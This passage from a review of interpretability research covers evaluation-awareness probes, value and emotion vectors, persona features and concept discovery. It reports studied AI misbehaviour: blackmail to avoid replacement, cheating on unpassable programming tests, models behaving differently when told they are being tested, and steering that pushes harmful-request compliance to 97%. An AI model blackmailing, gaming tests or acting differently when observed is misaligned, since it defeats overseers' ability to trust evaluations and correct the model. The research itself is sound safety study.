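| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores vary a lot, but the models all have the same average, so the model by itself accounts for none of the variance. The two framings also have the same average. All of the variance comes from how each model responds to each framing. In Noël's data, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance, so knowing which model produced a score barely helps predict the score.

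Testing on more questions would not help in the example, because it would only measure two contradictory rankings more precisely. Noël makes this exact with a formula from *generalizability theory*, a branch of psychological measurement:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + Q/n + R/kn)

M is the variance due to the models themselves, F the variance from their different reactions to framings, Q the variance from their different reactions to questions, and R the remaining variance. The number of framings is k, and the number of question sets is n. A reliability of 1 would mean that the study ranks models perfectly, and 0.8 is a common standard. With a single framing, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If the real differences between models were as large as those in published scores, about nine framings would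 be enough to reach 0.8.

The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If all the framings had corresponded to the same concept, the directions should have been much more alike.

A separate problem with the SAD questions is that those labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions written for the purpose, while the others are requests from real users. A simple classifier that only counts words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "would" for tests and "write" and "message" for requests. The classifier learned from labelled examples in the same set, an advantage the probes usually don't have. But its result shows that a control needs to cover much more than length and special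 characters.

Noël then took the contrast pairs that Manek had released and randomly reversed which member of each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions contain no information about testing, yet on average they reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. The scoring formula partly explains this, because it takes the best score from many layers and treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7.

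The exact figures apply only to a few small models. When Noël repeated the experiment with two other families, including models of up to 32 billion parameters, the trend with size again went in both directions, but the reliability of a single framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. Chaudhary and colleagues' finding that scores rise with size held after the one correction Noël could apply to it, although the correlation fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56. All these results concern the method of measuring awareness, and a model might recognise tests well even if that method does not work.

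### Several abilities under one name

Different measures of evaluation awareness also rank models differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families. They first asked the models to classify 500 conversations as tests or ordinary use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training models to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07.

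The researchers repeated the task with Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, in which layout no longer reveals the answer. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. One Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in a benchmark layout as a test. Rewording the SAD questions in neutral language also significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models.

Rewording affected probes much less. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on the original SAD questions and tested them on reworded versions of other SAD questions, including versions that made the models' own answers worse than chance. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The researchers conclude that the model keeps an internal record of whether it is being tested, even when its answer is wrong. But Noël's word counts suggest that a probe could do this well just by detecting the source of the text, because the reworded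 questions are still multiple-choice.

To find out whether the measures reflect a single ability, the researchers compared six of them across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly: models that were better at spotting tests were less easily swayed by how someone framed a harmful request (−0.79). The models' ability to spot tests in conversations was essentially unrelated to their performance on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) and to what probes could read from their activations (−0.11).

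Weak correlations are what one would expect if "evaluation awareness" covers several abilities, but poor measurement has the same effect. In psychology, a standard formula describes how much measurement error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If probe scores for these models were as unreliable as the single-framing scores in Noël's three families, the observed correlation would be between 0.11 and 0.51, even if the other measure were perfect and the true correlation were 1. With about 35 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the probes could miss a real connection. Unreliable probe scores would not explain the weak correlation between the two classification tasks, which involve no probes, though models can't differ much on a task where even the best one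 scores 0.622.

The effects on behaviour are better evidence that the name covers different things. Nayan and colleagues added a line to harmful requests saying that a grader would assess the answer, which lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Saying that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Both messages made the models more cautious, which doesn't fit the idea that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along its evaluation direction made it more likely to comply, and steering it the other way made it less likely. Random directions had no such effect. Telling models they were being tested therefore had the opposite effect to steering along the evaluation direction, although the first result is an average over 35 models and the second comes from one.

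Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what models represent with what they write. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted statements such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". At the best layer, the direction separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. An AI judge scored at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark 0 on a scale from 0 to 3.

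The probe did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's scores did not exceed 0.19 in any model, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the best result from random directions. The correlation would have been limited in any case because so few replies mention a test, so these low values don't establish a sharp divide between what the models represent and what they write. In the model that mentioned a test most often, 6% of replies did so, and even a probe that ranked all of those replies at the top could not have a correlation much above 0.4. In the model that mentioned one least often, 0.17% of replies did so, and the limit is about 0.07.

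When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards evaluation, the judge's average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The direction can therefore make a model write about being tested. But the direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so, as with the imaginary scheming direction in the first section, steering may change what the model writes about without changing what it believes.

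The team also compared versions of two Olmo models saved at different stages of training. Probes could already separate tests from real conversations before the models were trained to act as assistants, and did so better after the first round of that training. The direction barely changed after that, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between later stages, but the share of the larger model's replies that mentioned tests kept rising, from 0.9% at the start to 3.4% after the first round and 6.1% at the end. This again suggests that researchers should measure the direction and the mentions separately.

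### Measurements in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for situational awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It declined to blackmail him and did not say that it suspected a test, but the NLA's description of one of the model's activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

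To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and had the NLA describe the activations at those tokens. An AI grader then decided whether each description referred to a test. A conversation counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. It flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its replies.

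Counting a conversation when any one of its sampled tokens is flagged makes the result sensitive to small errors. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, independently, it would flag about 5% of conversations. The method can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. The researchers therefore use the rates only to compare conditions, not as the probability that Claude believes it is being tested.

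Since nobody can observe that belief directly, they checked whether the measurements changed when the belief should change:

- **Tests and real use.** The rates were higher on many tests than in real conversations, including ones that automatic filters had flagged as harmful. These were a harder comparison because their content can resemble that of safety tests.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt without that statement. Steering towards testing raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate.
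- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that the model may represent only artificial-looking prompts or benchmark layout. This objection applies to all three checks, and some descriptions that the grader counted as aware make this explanation a serious possibility. One describes the model as thinking through a question in the style of GPQA, a science benchmark, and another describes the format as matching a programming benchmark. A model could recognise an exam question and still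 assume that it was helping a student revise.

Researchers could test Šekrst and Geld's alternative by applying the NLA to Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. If the measurements varied with the prompt's layout, they would support the alternative. If the measurements varied with the prompt's purpose, layout could not explain them, but researchers would still have to find out which cues revealed the purpose.

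Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also considered asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the NLA partly because a follow-up question lets the model put together clues it had not connected while writing its reply, and partly because the model might not answer honestly.

### What developers report

Anthropic now includes measurements of this kind when it assesses its models before release. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, has a section on measuring unverbalized evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that internal evidence suggested the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of conversations from the main behavioural tests. When turns were counted instead of conversations, 6.5% showed such evidence without any mention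 of a test, 1.1% mentioned one, and 9.4% were unclear.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, uses a different measure, which cheema (2026) describes in a critical post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The earlier 29% is not comparable because that measure did not require any connection to a choice.

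This definition combines representing a test with acting differently because of it, which the research on open models found to be only loosely related. An increase from 36% to 43% could mean that the newer model recognises more tests, that recognition affects its choices more often, or that the tools detect such connections more easily. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had tried to estimate this in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting an evaluation direction.

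Changing what the model is told gives a more direct estimate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tends to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave reduced the share of attempts in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. The newer model responded much more strongly, though peralice calls the result tentative. But the line mentions both a test and the model's behaviour, and either could have made the model more careful. Adding a line that says a real customer will check how the agent behaved could separate the two effects.

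## What has been found when researchers look for values?

Researchers looking for values in a model can borrow a theory from psychology. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values, and that these values form a circle. The circle predicts how each pair of values should be related, so researchers can test for the whole arrangement in a model's activations as well as whether a probe for one value works.

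### Schwartz's theory

In this theory, a basic value is a broad goal that motivates people across many situations. The ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). Schwartz published the theory in 1992 with tests in 20 countries. The circle comes from questionnaires, using a method that places two values close together on a map if people's answers about them tend to be correlated.

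Values next to each other on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who cares a lot about power is likely to care about achievement too, and less likely to care about universalism. The values form four groups, with openness to change opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

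### Does the circle appear in activations?

The most direct test so far dates from September 2026. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a finer version of the theory with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. This gives a prediction for each pair:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart 0, and opposites −1.

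The researchers collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that does not. Most of the first kind came from real arguments that crowd workers had labelled with values, and a language model wrote most of the second kind. The researchers then made a steering vector for each value by seven methods. For each method, they subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine for all 190 pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between these cosines and the predictions:

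| Source of the vectors | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations for each value, with no contrast | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Three methods that train a vector to change the model's answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Even the best result leaves about three quarters of the variation in the cosines unexplained, although Abootorabi and colleagues point out that the circle is only approximate in people too. They calculate that the probability of such a correlation arising by chance is below one in ten trillion. This overstates the certainty because they treat the 190 cosines as independent, when all of them come from the same 20 vectors.

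The labels are a bigger problem because crowd workers could give one argument several values. If they often labelled the same arguments "benevolence" and "universalism", the two vectors would be similar however the model represents the values. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for the difference of means fell to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.43 in Llama. Only about half the examples in this test had a single label, so the true effect of overlapping labels could be larger. But the correlation for average activations also fell, to about 0.12, which suggests that changing the mix of examples lowered all the results. Paraphrasing every question and answer made little difference.

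In Qwen, the trained vectors moved the model towards the intended value almost as well as the others did, so steering can succeed without the circle. A trained vector only has to make the model choose the right answer, and many directions may do that. However, the trained vectors had less predictable side effects. Steering with the difference of means tended to favour neighbouring values and disfavour opposite ones, while in Llama the trained vectors tended to do the reverse.

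The circle was clearer in larger models. For the difference of means, the correlation rose from 0.25 in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 in one with 9 billion. But it fell to 0.24 in the version of the larger model trained to follow instructions. This drop fits better with the idea that models learn from human text how human values relate to each other. If the circle described the values that guide an assistant, one might expect this training to sharpen it.

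### Contaminated value vectors

Earlier work shows that a value vector can contain more than the value. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o for texts that do and don't express each of the ten values. The positive texts for "security" often contained the words "digital", "online" and "financial", and the negative texts hardly ever did, so a probe could have learned to detect computer security. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value in the same setting. This raised the overlap between the two sets' 25 most frequent words from 3 to 17. Yet when they read the new security vector as a prediction of the next word, the top word was still "Installing".

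In one layer of a Llama 2 model, values from the same Schwartz group had similar vectors, but so did security and self-direction, which conflict in Schwartz's theory. Jin and colleagues conclude that models don't reproduce the human value system. But their vectors may all share a component, such as one representing a character acting on a principle, which would make even opposites look similar. Abootorabi and colleagues removed any such component by subtracting the average vector.

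*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a model to express a value. Models answered 26,334 questions from real users, first with no instruction and then with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged which replies expressed the value, and the difference of means gave one vector for each condition. The direction the two vectors shared reproduced the circle fairly well at the level of the four groups, but the direction in which they differed did not.

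That second direction had more to do with obedience than with values. The differences for all ten values pointed roughly the same way, and steering along their average made models more obedient. Combined with a prompt that encouraged compliance, this steering raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests to a Llama model from 13.3% to 97.2%. A researcher who builds a "tradition" vector by telling a model to value tradition therefore also captures a willingness to follow instructions, much as some lie detectors track obedience more than truth.

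Han and colleagues use "intrinsic" for values that a model expresses without being instructed to, but a reply can express tradition because the user asked about a family ceremony. A model can also represent power and universalism as opposites without holding either value. The circular arrangement of values is evidence that models have learned how human values are related, but it doesn't show how a model ranks them when they conflict.

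Steering can at least show whether a value vector affects such rankings. Han and colleagues wrote dilemmas that set two values against each other, and steering with their vectors made models favour the intended value. In a separate test, steering towards power increased power-seeking in text-based games, and steering towards benevolence reduced it. In *BACH-V* (2026), value probes responded most to texts about the matching value, but steering hardly affected how the model treated abstract value concepts. These concepts may be unusually stable, or they may lie in regions of activation space where the steering has little effect.

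### Taxonomies built from behaviour

Researchers can also infer values from what models say and choose. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer on 242 survey questions and converts them into a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. The paper calls these ten scores a value vector, but they describe the model's answers, not its activations.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a language model to identify the values that Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, rather than starting from an existing list. They found 3,307 values and grouped them into five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Helpfulness and professionalism were among the most common. Neither is one of Schwartz's ten basic values, which suggests that a theory of what motivates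 people leaves out much of what an assistant is trained to care about. But this study didn't look inside the model either, and the language model that named the values had learned its vocabulary from people.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, avoided naming values at all. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula treats each utility as a quantity that varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

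probability of preferring A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and their utilities for gambles came closer to the expected value, as decision theory requires. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations, and the probes worked better in larger models.

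This is the only one of the three studies that examines the model's internals, and it measures a ranking directly. An advantage of such a probe is that its labels come from the model's own choices, but it may still detect something that merely predicts those choices, such as how good most people would consider an outcome.

### Borrowing words for emotions

The most thorough attempt to use a human vocabulary inside a model concerns emotions, which are related to values because they also bear on what a model prefers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four steps:

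1. List 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. Have Claude write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, showing a character's emotion without naming it.
3. Average Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, and subtract the average for all emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

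Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors varied most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and second most along a direction roughly from calm to intense ones. Psychologists call these dimensions *valence* and *arousal*. For 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, position along the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

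The vectors also affected what Claude chose. The researchers gave it a series of choices between two activities, drawn from a set of 64, and used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303.

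The effects on misconduct were larger. In one scenario, an early version of the model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, and did so 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it.

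### Where the arrangement comes from

Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised that the vectors were arranged by valence and arousal. They expected that a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar arrangement from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone, and they treated the result as a check that the vectors made sense.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested this by repeating the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, which had never been trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories to the same design. Gemma's vectors had much the same arrangement, with correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the match appeared only in late layers and only with the full list of words.

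Much of the structure was present before Gemma had done any processing. In the token embeddings, which don't depend on context, valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48, though arousal correlated at only 0.18. Stories about happy people contain different words from stories about miserable people, so a model can separate them by vocabulary. Hollowell concludes that the result describes how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it in fiction.

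The main directions are the ones along which the chosen vectors differ most, so a different word list could produce different directions. This list has many more unpleasant emotions, including "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", than pleasant ones.

The pattern also appears outside Claude's fiction. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used texts labelled with 27 emotions and found a roughly circular arrangement in Llama and Qwen models. This was partly a result of their method, because they fitted the two axes to the models' own ratings of the emotion words. But the axes also correlated with people's ratings of 44,728 English words. In Llama, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because the intensity of an emotion depends more on context.

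The arrangement can therefore come from human text and still be a real property of the models, which learned from that text. But it is little help in predicting how they behave. Steering Claude towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, although the two lie at opposite ends of the main dimension.

### Do the human words fit?

Some effects of the vectors don't match their names well. When the researchers steered Claude towards "desperate" on a programming task, it cheated more often, but its writing showed no clear sign of emotion. In one example, it methodically worked out that a formula would pass the tests. The same vector was active when Claude noticed that it had used much of its token budget. Desperate people often think less clearly, so a better name for the vector might be "pursuing a goal under pressure". Likewise, "calm" might generally restrain extreme actions.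 On this view, the human words are suitable when a model describes people's feelings but misleading when the same vectors influence how it carries out a task.

The human word "desperate" is at least partly right, though. The "desperate" vector also promotes words such as "bankrupt", and it was highly active on an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. The vector could combine a representation of human distress with a response to pressure. Researchers could separate the two using stories about people who are in despair but have nothing left to try, and stories about people who calmly race to meet a deadline. They could then steer the model with each part and see which causes the cheating.

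Sun and colleagues suggest that some effects of emotion steering may arise simply because it makes certain words more likely, without anything that resembles a change of mood. In Llama, steering towards high arousal reduced refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry", lie in a different part of the valence and arousal plane from words that begin a compliant reply, such as "sure", so steering may change how likely the model is to begin with one or the other.

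The vectors also do not show that Claude is in a lasting emotional state, because they mainly track the emotion relevant to the next few words and work in the same way for Claude, the user and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when it was not expressed. The probe did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The researchers describe the vectors as representations of emotion concepts that influence behaviour, and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

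### Personas found without a list

Earlier researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what changes inside the model by comparing the activity of SAE features before and after this kind of training. They then steered with the features that had become more active, to see which ones could cause or suppress the bad behaviour.

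The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. The team could also use it to predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

A researcher working from Schwartz's ten values would not have thought to look for this feature. It seems to represent a type of character with many values and habits, which may explain how training on code could affect so much of the model's other behaviour. People still influenced the result by defining the bad behaviour used to select features and by naming the feature.

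Researchers can instead start with a named trait and build a persona vector from a short description of it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. When further training changed a model's character, its activations usually shifted along the matching vector, so developers could use the vectors to spot unwanted changes.

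Researchers can also compare borrowed values with persona vectors. Han and colleagues found that their benevolence vectors were more similar to persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness than their power vectors were. This is convergent evidence for the label "benevolence", though both kinds of vector come from a difference of means over a model's replies.

### One trait word, several directions

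A trait that people describe with one word may be several things in a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguished agreeing with a user who is wrong from flattering the user and from agreeing with a user who is right. In several families of models, each behaviour had its own direction, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one without much effect on the others. A persona vector for "excessive agreeableness and flattery" would therefore combine at least two directions, and a monitor that used it could miss a model that agrees with false claims but never flatters.

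The emotion studies are another reason to doubt that "sycophancy" has a single meaning. Steering Claude towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made its replies more sycophantic. Sun and colleagues found that lowering arousal in Llama, which should make the model calmer, reduced sycophancy. The models may differ, "calm" may not be the same as low arousal, or the tests may have measured different kinds of sycophancy. The Claude test looked at whether the model pushed back against implausible claims, such as a user's belief that their paintings predict the future, so a gentle reply can count as sycophantic even if it never says the user is right.

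## What if a model uses concepts for which people have no words?

"Desperate" and "sycophancy" are imperfect names for directions in a model, but they capture at least part of what those directions do. A model could also rely on a distinction that no word comes close to describing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls such a distinction a *xeno-representation*. Researchers couldn't train a probe for one in the usual way, because they would have to label examples of something that people have no concept of.

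### New concepts from a chess program

The best evidence that such concepts exist comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for ideas that human players don't use (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023).

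AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, or lines. It prefers one line and rejects others, and the researchers assumed that a concept often explains the preference. They looked for it as follows:

1. Pick positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. The difference probably reflects something learned late in training.
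2. Record the activations at each step of the chosen line and of several rejected lines.
3. Find the vector v whose entries have the smallest total size (ignoring minus signs) while it meets this condition at every step *t*:

   v · (activation at step *t* of the chosen line) ≥ v · (activation at step *t* of a rejected line)

4. Search for other positions in which the same v meets the condition. These become puzzles that illustrate the concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

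Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The chosen line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 4), and a rejected line produces (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The chosen line must score at least 1 more at each step, because a vector of zeros would otherwise meet the condition. The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 1. This vector gives no weight to the second number, which is higher in the chosen line at only one of the two steps. If AlphaZero prefers a line because that line avoids something, the researchers instead require the chosen line to score lower.

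A vector found this way may represent a familiar idea or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept was *teachable*, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the puzzles. They trained this version on some puzzles and tested it on the rest. For the concepts shown in the paper, the earlier version improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

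They then tested whether each remaining concept was *novel*, by rebuilding its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on two collections of games:

novelty = error using *k* directions from human games − error using *k* directions from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. A positive score means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

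### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
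|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first placed the bishop elsewhere, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but acknowledge that this description may not capture it and that it isn't clear exactly what the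 two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four after studying.

Teaching can provide evidence for a concept that nobody can name. The researchers used the vector to group the puzzles. If studying some puzzles in a group helps a learner solve others in that group, the puzzles probably share a real pattern. But the learner may have picked up only something correlated with the concept, as a probe can.

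For the grandmasters, it is uncertain whether there was even a shared pattern. Unlike the experiment with networks, theirs had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that grandmasters look for unobvious ideas anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

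The test also depends on having correct answers. AlphaZero plays so much better than people that its moves can serve as the answer key, but a model that consistently puts honesty before kindness isn't right merely because it is consistent. Researchers could show people examples of a model's choices and see whether they can predict new ones. People who succeeded would have learned something about how the model chooses, which is useful for safety, but not whether it chooses well. Researchers would also need another source of contrasts, because a language model doesn't normally produce a list of rejected options with a score for each.

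### Inventing a word

People can't easily discuss a concept that exists only as a set of puzzles. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose giving such concepts new words, or *neologisms*. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to do this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model:

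1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, starting from the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept.
2. Collect questions that end with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and pair them with replies that show some behaviour, such as answering in one sentence.
3. Adjust only the new word's embedding, so that these replies become more probable, both in absolute terms and compared with the model's usual replies. The rest of the model stays the same.
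4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Put the model's definition into the prompt in place of the word, and see whether the behaviour returns. This is *plug-in evaluation*.

They measured the result as a share of the difference between the model's usual replies and the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the definition − usual score) ÷ (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym had looked like a failure. That is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2 sentences. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. *Discussing Learned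 Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the research, reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse style, so "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' own label did.

The researchers also asked Gemma 12 open questions about each word and had a Gemini model condense the answers into a longer definition. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed for four of the seven behaviours, and on average:

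| Behaviour | New word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The result for wrong answers shows a weakness of the test. The long definition told the model to give a random word or string of characters, avoid coherent explanations and make spelling mistakes. Such replies are wrong, and they scored as more wrong than the training examples, but "gibberish" is a poor definition of "incorrect". A definition can therefore pass the test without describing the concept correctly, if it causes behaviour that gets a similar score. Natural language autoencoders have a related problem, because a false description can still lead to a good reconstruction.

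Some of the synonyms probably came from the starting embedding and not from training. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

All seven behaviours were also human concepts that the researchers had chosen. An experiment by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim came closer to a model's own concept. They had a Gemma model rate its own replies, then trained a new word to represent the difference between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for replies that were extremely "good" in this sense, the model rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for replies that were extremely "not good". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", the model refused,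 saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. This fits the low ratings it often gave to refusals, and suggests that its idea of a bad answer differs from a cook's idea of a bad recipe, although people can still describe the difference in ordinary words.

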